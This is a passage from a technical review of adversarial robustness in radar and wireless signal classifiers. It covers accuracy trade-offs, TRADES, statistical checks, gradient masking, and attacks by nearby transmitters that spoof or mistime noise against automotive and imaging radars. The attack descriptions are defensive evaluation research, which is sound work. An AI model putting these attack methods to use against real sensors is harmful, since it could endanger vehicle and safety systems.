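Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. In the two spectrogram networks of Czerkawski and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy by seven and five points and raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 20% and 40%. Before accepting such a loss, a designer needs to know whether it is avoidable and whether both accuracy figures are reliable. Clean accuracy is easy to measure with enough recordings, but robust accuracy is harder because a score under PGD is only an upper limit on the score under the best possible attack. Random testing does not help much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

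### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple model in which the loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ηy, where η is so small that a single weak feature says almost nothing about the label. Averaging them keeps the mean at ηy but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d. The average therefore has the right sign with probability

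Φ(η√d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. If η is 3/√d, this comes to 99.87%, almost five points better than the strong feature alone. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03.

An attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves each feature's mean from η to −η, and the averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

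No combination of the features gives both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. In clean data, this happens when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which it is 5% of the time. Under attack, it happens when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which it is 95% of the time. The classifier receives the same kind of input in both cases, but the labels differ, so it can be right in only one. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times the clean error (95 divided by 5). A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

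Radar spectrograms plausibly contain both kinds of feature. The torso leaves a strong trace, while thousands of dim background cells may differ slightly on average between activities. Zhou and colleagues found that their ordinary ResNet-18 used the background, recognising floating by how much of the spectrogram it filled. The theoretical model probably overstates the problem, however, because it assumes that the weak features are independent. Neighbouring spectrogram cells are computed from overlapping stretches of signal, so there are far fewer independent features than cells.

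### Too little data or too small a network

In this model the loss remains even with unlimited training data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that real tasks work this way, because people can classify photographs correctly with or without a perturbation too small to notice, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and standard training narrowed as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered the argument from human ability by noting that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore fragile features that networks use. It is weaker still for radar, since few people can read a spectrogram reliably.

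Raghunathan and colleagues explain how adding correct data can make a network worse. In their example, the true relation between input and output is a staircase, and only a few samples are available. An ordinary fit gives a straight line, which is roughly right everywhere. Perturbed copies of the samples correctly show that the staircase is flat around each sample. A smooth curve that fits the copies as well has to bend between the samples, and it can be far off where samples are rare. With enough samples, every step is covered and the problem disappears.

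Their remedy, robust self-training, uses a standard network to label unlabelled data, then trains a second network adversarially on the original and newly labelled data together. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, standard training gave 95.2% clean and 0.8% robust accuracy, and PGD training gave 87.3% and 45.8%. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled photographs gave 91.8% and 58.5%, recovering more than half of the clean accuracy lost under PGD training. The method looks well suited to radar, because a sensor can record for weeks at little cost while labelling takes time. Neither Czerkawski and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tried it.

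Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this with small sets of handwritten digits, but the gain vanished as the sets grew. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports a 0.4% gain in clean accuracy after fine-tuning on PGD examples, also with sparse data. However, Czerkawski and colleagues had only 876 training recordings, and both of their spectrogram networks lost clean accuracy.

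A network may also be too simple to be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues consider this an incomplete explanation for deep networks, which are flexible enough to memorise random labels. A theorem in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) supports the idea that flexibility helps. For two classes and an unrestricted classifier, adversarial training with a small budget ε moves the decision boundary only slightly from its ideal position, by a distance of at most order √ε, or order ε if the ideal boundary is smooth.

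The theorem is of little use for radar because it requires too many samples for a spectrogram, which has tens of thousands of inputs. The number of samples grows as ε to the power −Cd, where d is the number of inputs and C lies between 1.5 and 3. If ε is 0.1 and C is 2, two inputs require about 10,000 samples, and each further input multiplies that by 100.

### What robustness has cost in practice

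Researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is inherent to adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes it as inherent but cites theoretical work that casts doubt on this, and the paper aims to raise both accuracies together. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) links the trade-off to the features a network learns and lists additional unlabelled data as one way to ease it.

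The size of the loss in clean accuracy is clearer than its cause. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with networks given standard training. The last two columns of the table give the average loss in percentage points, the first for comparisons between the same or related architectures and the second for identical architectures only.

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss, similar network | Loss, same network |
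|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and training for robustness to the same attack budget lowered its clean accuracy by about twice as much. Czerkawski and colleagues' losses of five and seven points, with six classes, are ordinary by this standard. Bunzel mainly complains that papers on robust networks rarely report the same network's accuracy without adversarial training. A buyer then cannot tell a loss of two points, which may be acceptable, from one of ten, which may make the network unusable. Both radar studies do include this comparison.

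### How TRADES sets the balance

TRADES gives the designer direct control over the exchange. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it from a simple identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack within the budget can push across a decision boundary. Czerkawski and colleagues' adversarially trained Model B had 84% clean and 40% robust accuracy, so its natural error was 16% and its boundary error was at least 44%.

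The two terms of the TRADES loss, the clean loss and the divergence weighted by β, correspond to these two errors. The effect of β is easiest to see with two hypothetical networks that have to choose between two classes:

| Network | Correct class, clean | Correct class, perturbed | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

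Training favours the confident network when β is 1 and the cautious one, whose answer changes less under attack, when β is 6. A very large β favours a network that gives the same answer to every input. Such a network has no boundary error, but with six equally frequent activities it is right only 17% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues measured the exchange with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column of this table is calculated from their results.

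| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.5 |

Giving up the first few points of clean accuracy adds a lot of robustness, while giving up the last few adds very little. The rate depends on the task. On handwritten digits, the same increase in β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. *SORA* (2026) still uses a β of 6 for CIFAR-10, following the original recommendation, but there is no special reason to use that value for spectrograms. A radar designer would have to train with several values of β and make the same table from validation data.

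### How much a few hundred recordings can prove

If a network has accuracy a on n independent test recordings, the standard error of that accuracy is

√( a(1 − a) / n )

On Czerkawski and colleagues' 438 test recordings, an accuracy of 0.86 has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, and robust accuracies near 0.40 have a standard error of 2.3 points.

The one-point accuracy gap between Zhou and colleagues' standard and adversarially trained indoor networks is only four recordings if the test set held 384 recordings. They do not state its size, but every indoor accuracy they published matches a whole number of recordings out of 384. A test set of 360, a fifth of the 1,800 recordings they describe, could not produce those accuracies. A multiple of 384 could, but even 768 recordings would be an unusually large share of the data.

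Both networks were tested on the same recordings, so the right comparison is McNemar's test, which counts only the recordings on which they disagree. The strongest case for a real loss would be four disagreements, all against the adversarially trained network. If the training made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur 12.5% of the time. With ten disagreements against it and six in its favour, that probability rises to 45%. The 1.6-point loss on the aquatic data is no better supported. If Zhou and colleagues tested on a fifth of their roughly 3,000 clips, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the clips overlap.

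Czerkawski and colleagues' seven-point loss in clean accuracy for Model A is better supported. The standard network made about 61 errors and the adversarially trained version about 92. The evidence for a real loss is weakest if the two networks never failed on the same recording, but even then chance would produce such an uneven split less than 2% of the time. Under the same assumption, the probability for Model B's five-point loss is about 5%, which is borderline.

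These calculations leave out two kinds of uncertainty. Recordings of one person resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of recordings of different people. If 20 people each contributed an equal share of the 438 recordings, and the results for each person had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Results also vary between training runs because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A designer can measure this variation by training each network several times. Reducing the sampling error alone to half a point at 90% accuracy takes 3,600 independent recordings.

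### Choosing an operating point

Robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget ε is a poor basis for choosing between networks, because the network that does best at a large ε may do worst at a small one. A robustness curve shows accuracy at every ε from zero up. Its left end is clean accuracy, and the point where it crosses 50% is the median size of perturbation needed to fool the network. Czerkawski and colleagues measured robust accuracy only at ±0.1, so their results do not show whether Model A, which scored 20%, would score 30% or 70% at half that budget. For radar, the horizontal axis should also have a physical unit, such as decibels at the network's input.

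*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks on perturbations of varying size and reports five points on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size for CIFAR-10. Its ResNet-18 scored 92.1% on clean images, 80.4% at 2/255, 66.7% at 4/255 and 43.5% at 8/255. Giving clean images twice the weight in training improved all these figures slightly. With a larger network, the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points. Such settings therefore need to be tested on the network that will go into the product.

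The drop in accuracy from clean to altered data can make a poor network look robust. Zhou and colleagues calculated a relative corruption error that compares these drops. On the aquatic data, a network that combined convolutional and memory layers scored 20% better than the ResNet-18 on this measure, although it made 11% more errors on the distorted recordings. Its drop was smaller because its clean accuracy was six points lower.

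If attacks were random events, the choice would be simple arithmetic. Adversarial training reduces the total number of errors when the share of inputs under attack exceeds

Δc / (Δc + Δr)

where Δc is the loss of clean accuracy and Δr the gain in robust accuracy. For Czerkawski and colleagues' Model B, with a loss of 5 points and a gain of 40, the break-even share is 11%. For Model A it is 26%. If Model A trains on time shifts in any case, adding PGD examples costs one point and gains 28, so the share falls to about 3%.

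However, some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose a fall detector analyses 1,000 recordings, 50 of which show a fall, and a missed fall is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. The rates in this table are invented.

| Network and data | Missed falls | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 2% | 1% | 99.0% | 60 |
| Robust, clean | 4% | 3% | 97.0% | 129 |
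| Standard, under attack | 60% | 5% | 92.3% | 1,548 |
| Robust, under attack | 20% | 10% | 89.5% | 595 |

Even under attack, the standard network has higher overall accuracy than the robust one, because accuracy mostly reflects the 950 recordings without a fall. When errors are weighted by how serious they are, however, the standard network does 2.6 times worse. The robust network does better on this weighted measure once about 7% of recordings are under attack. Robustness curves should therefore be drawn separately for each class, and for any pair of classes that is especially dangerous to confuse. Carlini and colleagues give the similar example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

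Given these penalties for missed falls and false alarms, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a fall exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This threshold works only if the network's probabilities are reliable. Adversarial training changes those probabilities, as the TRADES example shows, so a threshold chosen for the standard network should not be reused for the robust one.

An attacker can also choose when to attack. Someone who wants a fall to go unnoticed will attack only during the fall, so an average over all recordings understates the danger. A designer who expects deliberate attacks may do better to set the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy and then, within that limit, choose the network that misses the fewest dangerous events at the design budget.

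### Exposing false robustness

Robust accuracy may be high only because the attack failed to find perturbations that would fool the network. In gradient masking, these perturbations still exist, but the network's gradient no longer points towards them. This can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked classifiers for voting ballots, found networks so confident that floating-point rounding turned their gradients into exact zeros, which reduced PGD's steps to zero. A modified loss function fixed the problem.

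Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES can also produce masking. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that were identical except for the random seed. AutoAttack, in the table, combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. One of the four, Square, is a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

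| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square alone | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Anyone who tested only with PGD would have preferred the unstable network, because it scored better on both clean and PGD-attacked data. For the same reason, choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on PGD-attacked validation data can mean selecting a network just when its gradients become useless.

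Masking was much more likely at low values of β. At a learning rate of 0.1 and across three batch sizes, it appeared in all 30 runs with β at 1, in 17 of 30 with β at 3, and in one of 30 with β at 6. Small batches and high learning rates also raised the risk. Radar data sets are small, which encourages small batches, but they also have few classes, which should help because masking was more likely with more classes. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how well the attack converges during training and adding Gaussian noise to the inputs when it stops converging.

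The simplest check for a weak attack is to run it for longer and from more starting points, and to count a recording as robust only if it survives every run. Accuracy should level off as the attack runs longer. Zhang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, for example, scored 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000. Levelling off doesn't prove that the attack is strong, however, since a masked gradient can stop 1,000 steps as easily as 20. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that single-step attacks should not do far worse than multi-step ones, because a large gap suggests that the gradient at the original input points in a useless direction.

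A tester should also use attacks that work in different ways, including at least one that doesn't use gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites tests of 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When each network faced the worst of these attacks, accuracy was below random guessing, even where average accuracy across the attacks had improved. Standard attacks with default settings are not enough either. Carlini and colleagues want testers to ask why a defence might stop existing attacks and then to build an attack that gets around the defence.

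Black-box attacks should never beat white-box ones, because an attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of a camera detector, calls a violation of this rule the primary sign of masking. Czerkawski and colleagues' results for cadence-velocity diagrams violate it by two points. Both attacks used the same test recordings, so if their budgets were equal, sampling error cannot explain the violation.

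Raising the budget also tests whether the attack is working. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so accuracy that rises with ε proves that the attack is failing. On a spectrogram scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every cell to 0.5. The network must then give every recording the same answer, so with six equally frequent activities its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 17%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any recording with another, and accuracy should reach zero unless the network always gives the same answer. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) used this check and also confirmed that the loss rose linearly with the size of an FGSM perturbation, as it should where the gradient is informative. In *Keep It Real* (2025), which tested defences that compress images before classifying them, 400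 steps of PGD with a large budget defeated every model but one, whose apparent robustness the paper attributes to gradient masking.

For radar, the most likely source of error is the processing before the network. An attack on raw radar samples needs correct gradients through the Fourier transforms, the conversion to decibels, the scaling and the resizing. *Auto-ART* describes the same problem in image defences that clean their input with a generative model, where wrong gradients through the cleaning stage made the defences look stronger than they were. A tester can check the radar gradients by changing one sample slightly and comparing the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts.

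Some faults pass this check. If the software clips everything more than 60 dB below the peak to a floor, the gradient for a cell below that floor is correctly zero, because a tiny change leaves the cell clipped. PGD then gets no gradient from thousands of cells that a somewhat larger change could raise above the floor. A smooth substitute for the clipping, like the one for the CFAR threshold, solves this.

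### Keeping people and recordings apart

None of these checks helps if the test data resemble the training data too closely. Czerkawski and colleagues did not keep the people in their training and test sets separate. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same 5.8 GHz collection and shows that separating people takes care. The recordings come from seven campaigns that reused participant numbers, so one number can stand for several people. The study kept all recordings with the same number on the same side of each split. This sometimes groups different people together, but no person appears on both sides.

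The same study cut the 10-second walking recordings into two 5-second halves to make all durations equal, which implies that the recordings of other activities are shorter. Without this step, a network that receives every recording resized to the same width could recognise walking partly by how compressed it looks. That clue would raise clean accuracy in the laboratory but would not help in a product that analyses a continuous signal.

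The study's second data set, MAD, is better for measuring small differences. It contains 17,716 spectrograms of 100 people, recorded at 9.8 GHz and balanced by age group and gender. A stricter split is likely to change robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy, as it did in Yang and Yang's gait experiments.

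## Testing against disturbances transmitted at the radar

An attacker who transmits a radio signal can make only some of the changes that a digital attack can, but with enough power those changes can be far larger than any in the network's training data. Whether adversarial training helps against a real transmitter depends on how much the transmitter's changes overlap with those used in training.

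### When digital robustness carries over

As before, s is the raw signal without an attack, F is the radar's processing, and a is any disturbance that the attacker's transmitter can cause at the receiving antenna. Digital robustness carries over if

F(s + a) − F(s) ∈ B for every such a

where B is the set of perturbations that training covers, for example all those that change no cell by more than ε. Every input the transmitter can cause is then one that a digital attack could also have produced. The network's accuracy under the worst transmission therefore cannot be lower than its accuracy under the worst digital attack on the same recordings.

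A single cell can break the condition. If the limit is 6 dB per cell, a transmission that raises most cells by 1 dB and one faint cell by 7 dB lies outside B. The network's output may still be correct, but its digital score is no longer a reason to expect that. Whether the condition holds also depends on the recording, because a transmission that hardly changes the echo of a nearby car can raise an empty cell by 40 dB.

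Even when the condition holds, training may cover less of B than its budget suggests. FGSM examples lie at the edges of the permitted range, so training on them covers little in between. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) trained a network this way to recognise the modulation of communications signals. With a training ε of 0.005, it resisted attacks at 0.0025 and 0.001 better than an ordinary network, but it could do worse against much weaker attacks, which are also within the budget. Varying ε during training would cover the range more evenly.

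### Mistimed noise at an ultra-wideband radar

Guesmi and Alouani come closest to testing these limits on an automotive radar. Their sensor sends short pulses at 3 to 4 GHz, well below the millimetre-wave band, and has a range of 6 to 10 metres. Over three months they recorded cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams outdoors on a university campus. A small convolutional network with about 90,000 weights classifies each frame from its 660 raw samples. They trained it on 800 frames and tested it on 294, with a clean accuracy of 99.3%, or two errors. They do not state whether frames of the same scene could appear in both the training and test sets.

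Because this network reads raw samples, the condition for carrying over is simple: no sample of the received disturbance may exceed ε.

With perfect timing, PGD at an ε of 0.002 fooled the network on 87% of the frames. When the noise arrived with a random delay, the figure fell to 1%, about the same as the error rate without an attack. The drop is this large partly because a delay of one sample (0.13 nanoseconds) is close to half a cycle at 3.5 GHz (0.14 nanoseconds), so it almost inverts the noise. A 4-centimetre change in the attacker's distance is enough to cause this delay.

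Guesmi and Alouani then optimised a single noise pattern over many recordings and many random delays, so that the attack would not require knowing either in advance. They also confined the noise to the frequency band that holds 95% of the echoes' power. At an ε of 0.05, filtering out all other frequencies had reduced the success of ordinary universal noise by 34%, and that of noise optimised only for unknown timing by 20%.

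| Noise | Fits one recording | Exact timing | Stays in the echo band | ε | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | Yes | No | 0.002 | 87% |
| PGD, mistimed | Yes | No | No | 0.002 | 1% |
| Universal, PGD-based | No | Yes | No | 0.05 | 92% |
| Optimised for unknown timing | No | No | Yes | 0.02 | Over 54% |
| Optimised for unknown timing | No | No | Yes | 0.05 | 84% |
| White noise | No | No | No | 0.02 | 17% |

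The first and fifth rows show the effect of the physical limits. An attacker who doesn't know the recording or the timing needs 25 times the amplitude, or 28 dB more power, to fool the network about as often. In free space, moving the transmitter from 50 metres to 2 metres away increases the received power of a one-way signal by the same amount. Timing and filtering therefore remove many of the attacker's options, but a closer or stronger transmitter can compensate.

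Limited bandwidth has a similar effect. A signal with 1 GHz of bandwidth that lasts one 86-nanosecond frame has only about 170 independent values, while a digital attacker can set all 660 samples. An attacker with fewer independent values has fewer ways to fool the network, but may still find one by using more power.

The comparison with white noise may overstate the advantage of the optimised noise. Guesmi and Alouani gave both the same "magnitude". If that means the peak value, the white noise probably carried less energy, because random noise rarely comes near its peak. PGD also seems poorly configured, since the simpler FGSM did better at small budgets (93% against 87% at 0.002). The PGD figures may therefore understate the danger from an attacker with exact timing.

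Shorter bursts fooled the network less often but were harder to detect. At an ε of 0.03, cutting the noise from 600 to 50 samples lowered its highest spectral peak by a factor of eight.

### Training at one budget and attacking at another

Guesmi and Alouani also trained the network on PGD examples, with an ε of 0.002 and 20 steps of 0.0005. Clean accuracy stayed at 99%. Weak noise then succeeded less often, but stronger noise still fooled the network, as did noise repeated continuously instead of sent in one burst.

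Most of the optimised noise in the study had an ε of 0.02 to 0.05, which is 10 to 25 times the training budget and far outside B. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how well adversarial training works when the test and training budgets match. Even a repeated or continuous signal is outside B only if its amplitude exceeds 0.002, because PGD could already change all 660 samples during training.

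The chosen budget of 0.002 also had little practical value, because mistimed PGD noise at that level was harmless even to the undefended network. The training therefore mainly prepared the network for an attacker with perfect timing. Training with random delays at a budget of 0.02 or 0.05 would have been more informative. Guesmi and Alouani warn that larger budgets could lower clean accuracy, but did not measure by how much.

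They describe an attacker with a software-defined radio and a directional antenna, but they measured the success rates by adding noise to recorded frames in software. They say that the attack also worked at several distances with a clear line of sight, provided the noise was strong enough to make up for the longer path, and failed without one, but they give no set-up or figures for these tests. The success rates therefore don't account for the attacker's hardware, the path through the air or how the receiver would have altered the noise.

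### The path from the attacker to the receiver

As a signal travels between two antennas, it weakens, its phase shifts, and reflections add delayed copies. Engineers call the combined effect the channel. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) found that a perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver affects only that receiver. However, the channel is not a reliable defence. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) found that networks remain vulnerable when fading and obstacles weaken the signal, and it includes attackers with limited knowledge of the channel. Restuccia and colleagues (2022), who experimented with software-defined radios, conclude that an attacker must account for the channel when designing the perturbation.

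The channel of a 77 GHz car radar changes quickly. One millimetre of extra path turns the phase of a one-way signal by about 92 degrees, and a car at 20 metres per second covers a millimetre in 50 microseconds, roughly the length of one chirp. An attacker can allow for a steady speed, but an error of 0.1 metres per second in the speed estimate adds up to a millimetre within 10 milliseconds. Attacks that depend on exact phase are therefore much harder to carry out against a moving car than against a fixed sensor.

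Most tests with real transmissions come from communications research. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, sent altered signals between two software-defined radios 4 to 16 feet apart. Random phase shifts were crucial both for training the classifier to recognise signals received over the air and for making universal perturbations that still worked after passing through the channel. In simulations, strong noise added after the perturbation eliminated the effect of universal perturbations, whereas PGD still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation.

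The over-the-air test was easier for the attacker than an attack on a radar would be. A cable synchronised the radios' clocks, and the perturbation travelled with the signal, so both weakened equally with distance, whereas a radar's echo and an attacker's signal take different paths. Such tests also need a clean baseline, because even without an attack, the classifier's performance on unaltered signals fell by 5.4% between simulation and a transmission over 4 feet.

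Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, attacked one network that locates a device from its radio signals and another that predicts the channel to a phone. Their attacker has one antenna, shares no clock with the victim and does not know when the victim transmits. It can estimate the channel by listening to the base station, because the channel is the same in both directions.

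| Target | Without attack | Effect of optimised noise | Effect of random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, median error | 1.04 m | 71 cm more | 2 cm more |
| Channel prediction, median signal-to-noise ratio | 17.8 dB | 4.1 dB lower | 2.1 dB lower |

Random noise caused about half of the damage to the channel predictor but hardly any of the damage to the locator. Without a comparison with random noise, a tester could mistake the effect of added power for the effect of the waveform's design.

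The channel also affects how a designer should simulate attacks for training. Xing and colleagues distort the signal and the perturbation together, which suits a jammer that transmits both. Someone beside the road controls only the disturbance, so the distortions T should apply to that alone:

min over θ of E[ max over a of average over T of L(θ, F(s + T(a)), y) ]

Here a is limited by transmit power and bandwidth, and T stands for random delays, phases and reflections. The inner search is for a waveform that works well on average over the channels, because the attacker cannot know the exact channel. No published radar study appears to have trained a network this way. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues describe physical adversarial signals against wireless activity recognition as an unaddressed challenge.

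### Measured waveforms and simulated attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues work closer to the automotive band. They use two 76–81 GHz sensors of a common FMCW type, but for close-range imaging, as in airport scanners. One sensor scans an object from 31,250 positions about 23 centimetres away, while the other transmits from beside the object.

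To isolate the attack waveform, they recorded the scene once with the second sensor silent and once with it transmitting, aligned the two recordings and subtracted one from the other. They collected about 40,000 attack waveforms, but the sensors were hard to synchronise, so getting a usable one often took many attempts. The measurements confirm that a transmitted chirp can pass through a real receiver and look like an echo. They simulated the attacks on the images because inexpensive sensors cannot keep the required timing through a scan that may last hours.

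The simulated attacker knows the scanner's positions, timing and waveforms, and can reconstruct the signal it receives. Dorje and colleagues tested five classical and five deep-learning algorithms, each with ten objects and ten images that the attacker wanted to produce. The table shows average scores on the structural similarity index, where identical images score 1, for an attack with a tenth of the sensing power. The averages are calculated from the published results for each algorithm.

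| Attack | Algorithms | Similarity to the true image | Similarity to the attacker's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the object | Classical | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| | Learned | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Replace the object | Classical | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| | Learned | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The learned algorithms were more robust than the classical ones at this power, although Dorje and colleagues do not report any adversarial training. They call the result surprising. Without a power limit, hiding the object took on average 4.6 times the sensing power against the learned algorithms and 0.23 times against the classical ones.

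The learned algorithms may be less robust than they appear. The simplest classical algorithm, back-projection, is linear, so the best attack is easy to find. The search found one that hid the object almost perfectly with 6% of the sensing power, in effect by cancelling the echo. No algorithm, learned or classical, can recover an echo that has been cancelled at the receiver. Yet against the learned algorithms, the search settled on waveforms that used 25 to 200 times as much power and hid the object less well. It probably got stuck on a weaker attack, much as PGD does when a network's gradients are unhelpful. There are other possible explanations. A learned algorithm may not turn an empty recording into a blank image, and three of the five work only on simulated recordings, which may be scaled differently.

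The attack that replaces the object also shows the limits of training on images. If a recogniser examined these images for weapons, adversarial training with a small ε would not prepare it for an image of a different object, because such a change lies far outside B and the correct label no longer matches what the image shows. Dorje and colleagues suggest defences that act earlier, such as varying the waveform unpredictably so that an attacker cannot synchronise with it.

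### Estimating the strength of an attack first

A defender who cannot predict the attacker's power could train several networks and choose between them during operation. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler simulated such a defence for their modulation classifier, which distinguishes 11 types of signal. A separate network first estimates whether the attack strength ε is 0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005. The signal then goes to a classifier trained on adversarial examples of that strength.

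The estimator was right 72% of the time and within one step 97% of the time. At high signal-to-noise ratios, the complete system reached about 76% accuracy on clean signals, slightly less than the ordinary network over part of the range. Under attack, it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the ordinary network at an ε of 0.005.

The gain depended on the type of attack. Training the classifiers on FGSM examples improved their accuracy against DeepFool by only 8%. After training on DeepFool examples, accuracy reached 57% at high signal-to-noise ratios.

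These results probably overstate the protection. As the defence is described, the attacker steals the original network, and the defender then retrains a new one. An attacker with the new weights could design noise against the retrained classifiers, or cause the estimator to choose the wrong one. The defence tests also left out the timing errors that Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler studied separately. In those experiments, a shift of one sample considerably weakened FGSM noise. On their other data set, which contains Wi-Fi and mobile-phone signals, mistimed noise still did more harm than white noise of equal energy.

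Estimating an attack's strength is attractive for radar because received interference can vary by tens of decibels. But the estimator has to distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in the scene, such as a lorry driving past. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler had a simpler task because they had only four fixed strengths to choose from.

### A fair test

A fair test uses the same perturbation budget for training and testing, derived from the attacker's equipment and shortest distance to the radar. An ε copied from other work is unsuitable because the same relative power can correspond to very different values of ε. In the two data sets of Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal corresponds to an ε of 0.25 in one and 0.002 in the other. After testing at the chosen budget, the tester can raise the power above it to find the point at which the defence fails.

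The comparison needs at least three networks with the same architecture, trained on the same recordings: one with ordinary training, one with added random noise or interference of the same power as the adversarial perturbations, and one with adversarial training. The attacker should optimise a new waveform against each network's final weights and whole processing chain. Each network should also be tested with white noise at the same received power as the attack waveform.

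The test data should use different timings and channels from the training data, just as it should use different people. If training uses simulated reflections from a car park, the test might take place on a street, with other distances and angles and a different transmitter. Delays should be random, with no cable or shared clock between the attacker and the radar. A separate run with perfect synchronisation would show how much of the protection comes from the attacker's poor timing, which better equipment could correct.

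The final test has to use real transmissions, in a shielded hall or at a licensed site. The tester records every kind of scene with the transmitter off, with white noise and with the optimised waveform. In a static scene, subtracting the processed recordings shows whether the disturbance stayed inside B. People never move in exactly the same way twice, so for them the tester can record the disturbance alone and add it to clean recordings in software. This works as long as the combined signal does not overload the receiver. Sorting the results by whether the disturbance stayed inside B makes failures easier to interpret:

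| Disturbance | Network correct | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside B | Robustness carried over in this case | Training did not protect this recording; if it passed the digital test, that test missed a perturbation |
| Outside B | The network coped with more than its budget, or the attack was weak | The training budget did not cover this transmitter |

Each network is attacked with a different waveform, so the tester cannot reuse the same attacked recordings across networks and loses the advantage of a paired comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true accuracies of 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 350 independent recordings per network, more than the 294 in Guesmi and Alouani's test set.

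## Testing against false objects and hidden objects

In a spoofing attack, a transmitter causes a radar to report an object that does not exist or a real one in the wrong place. In a concealment attack, a transmitter or a reflecting material hides a real object. Both can produce large changes in a few cells, which ordinary adversarial training does not cover because it uses small changes in many cells.

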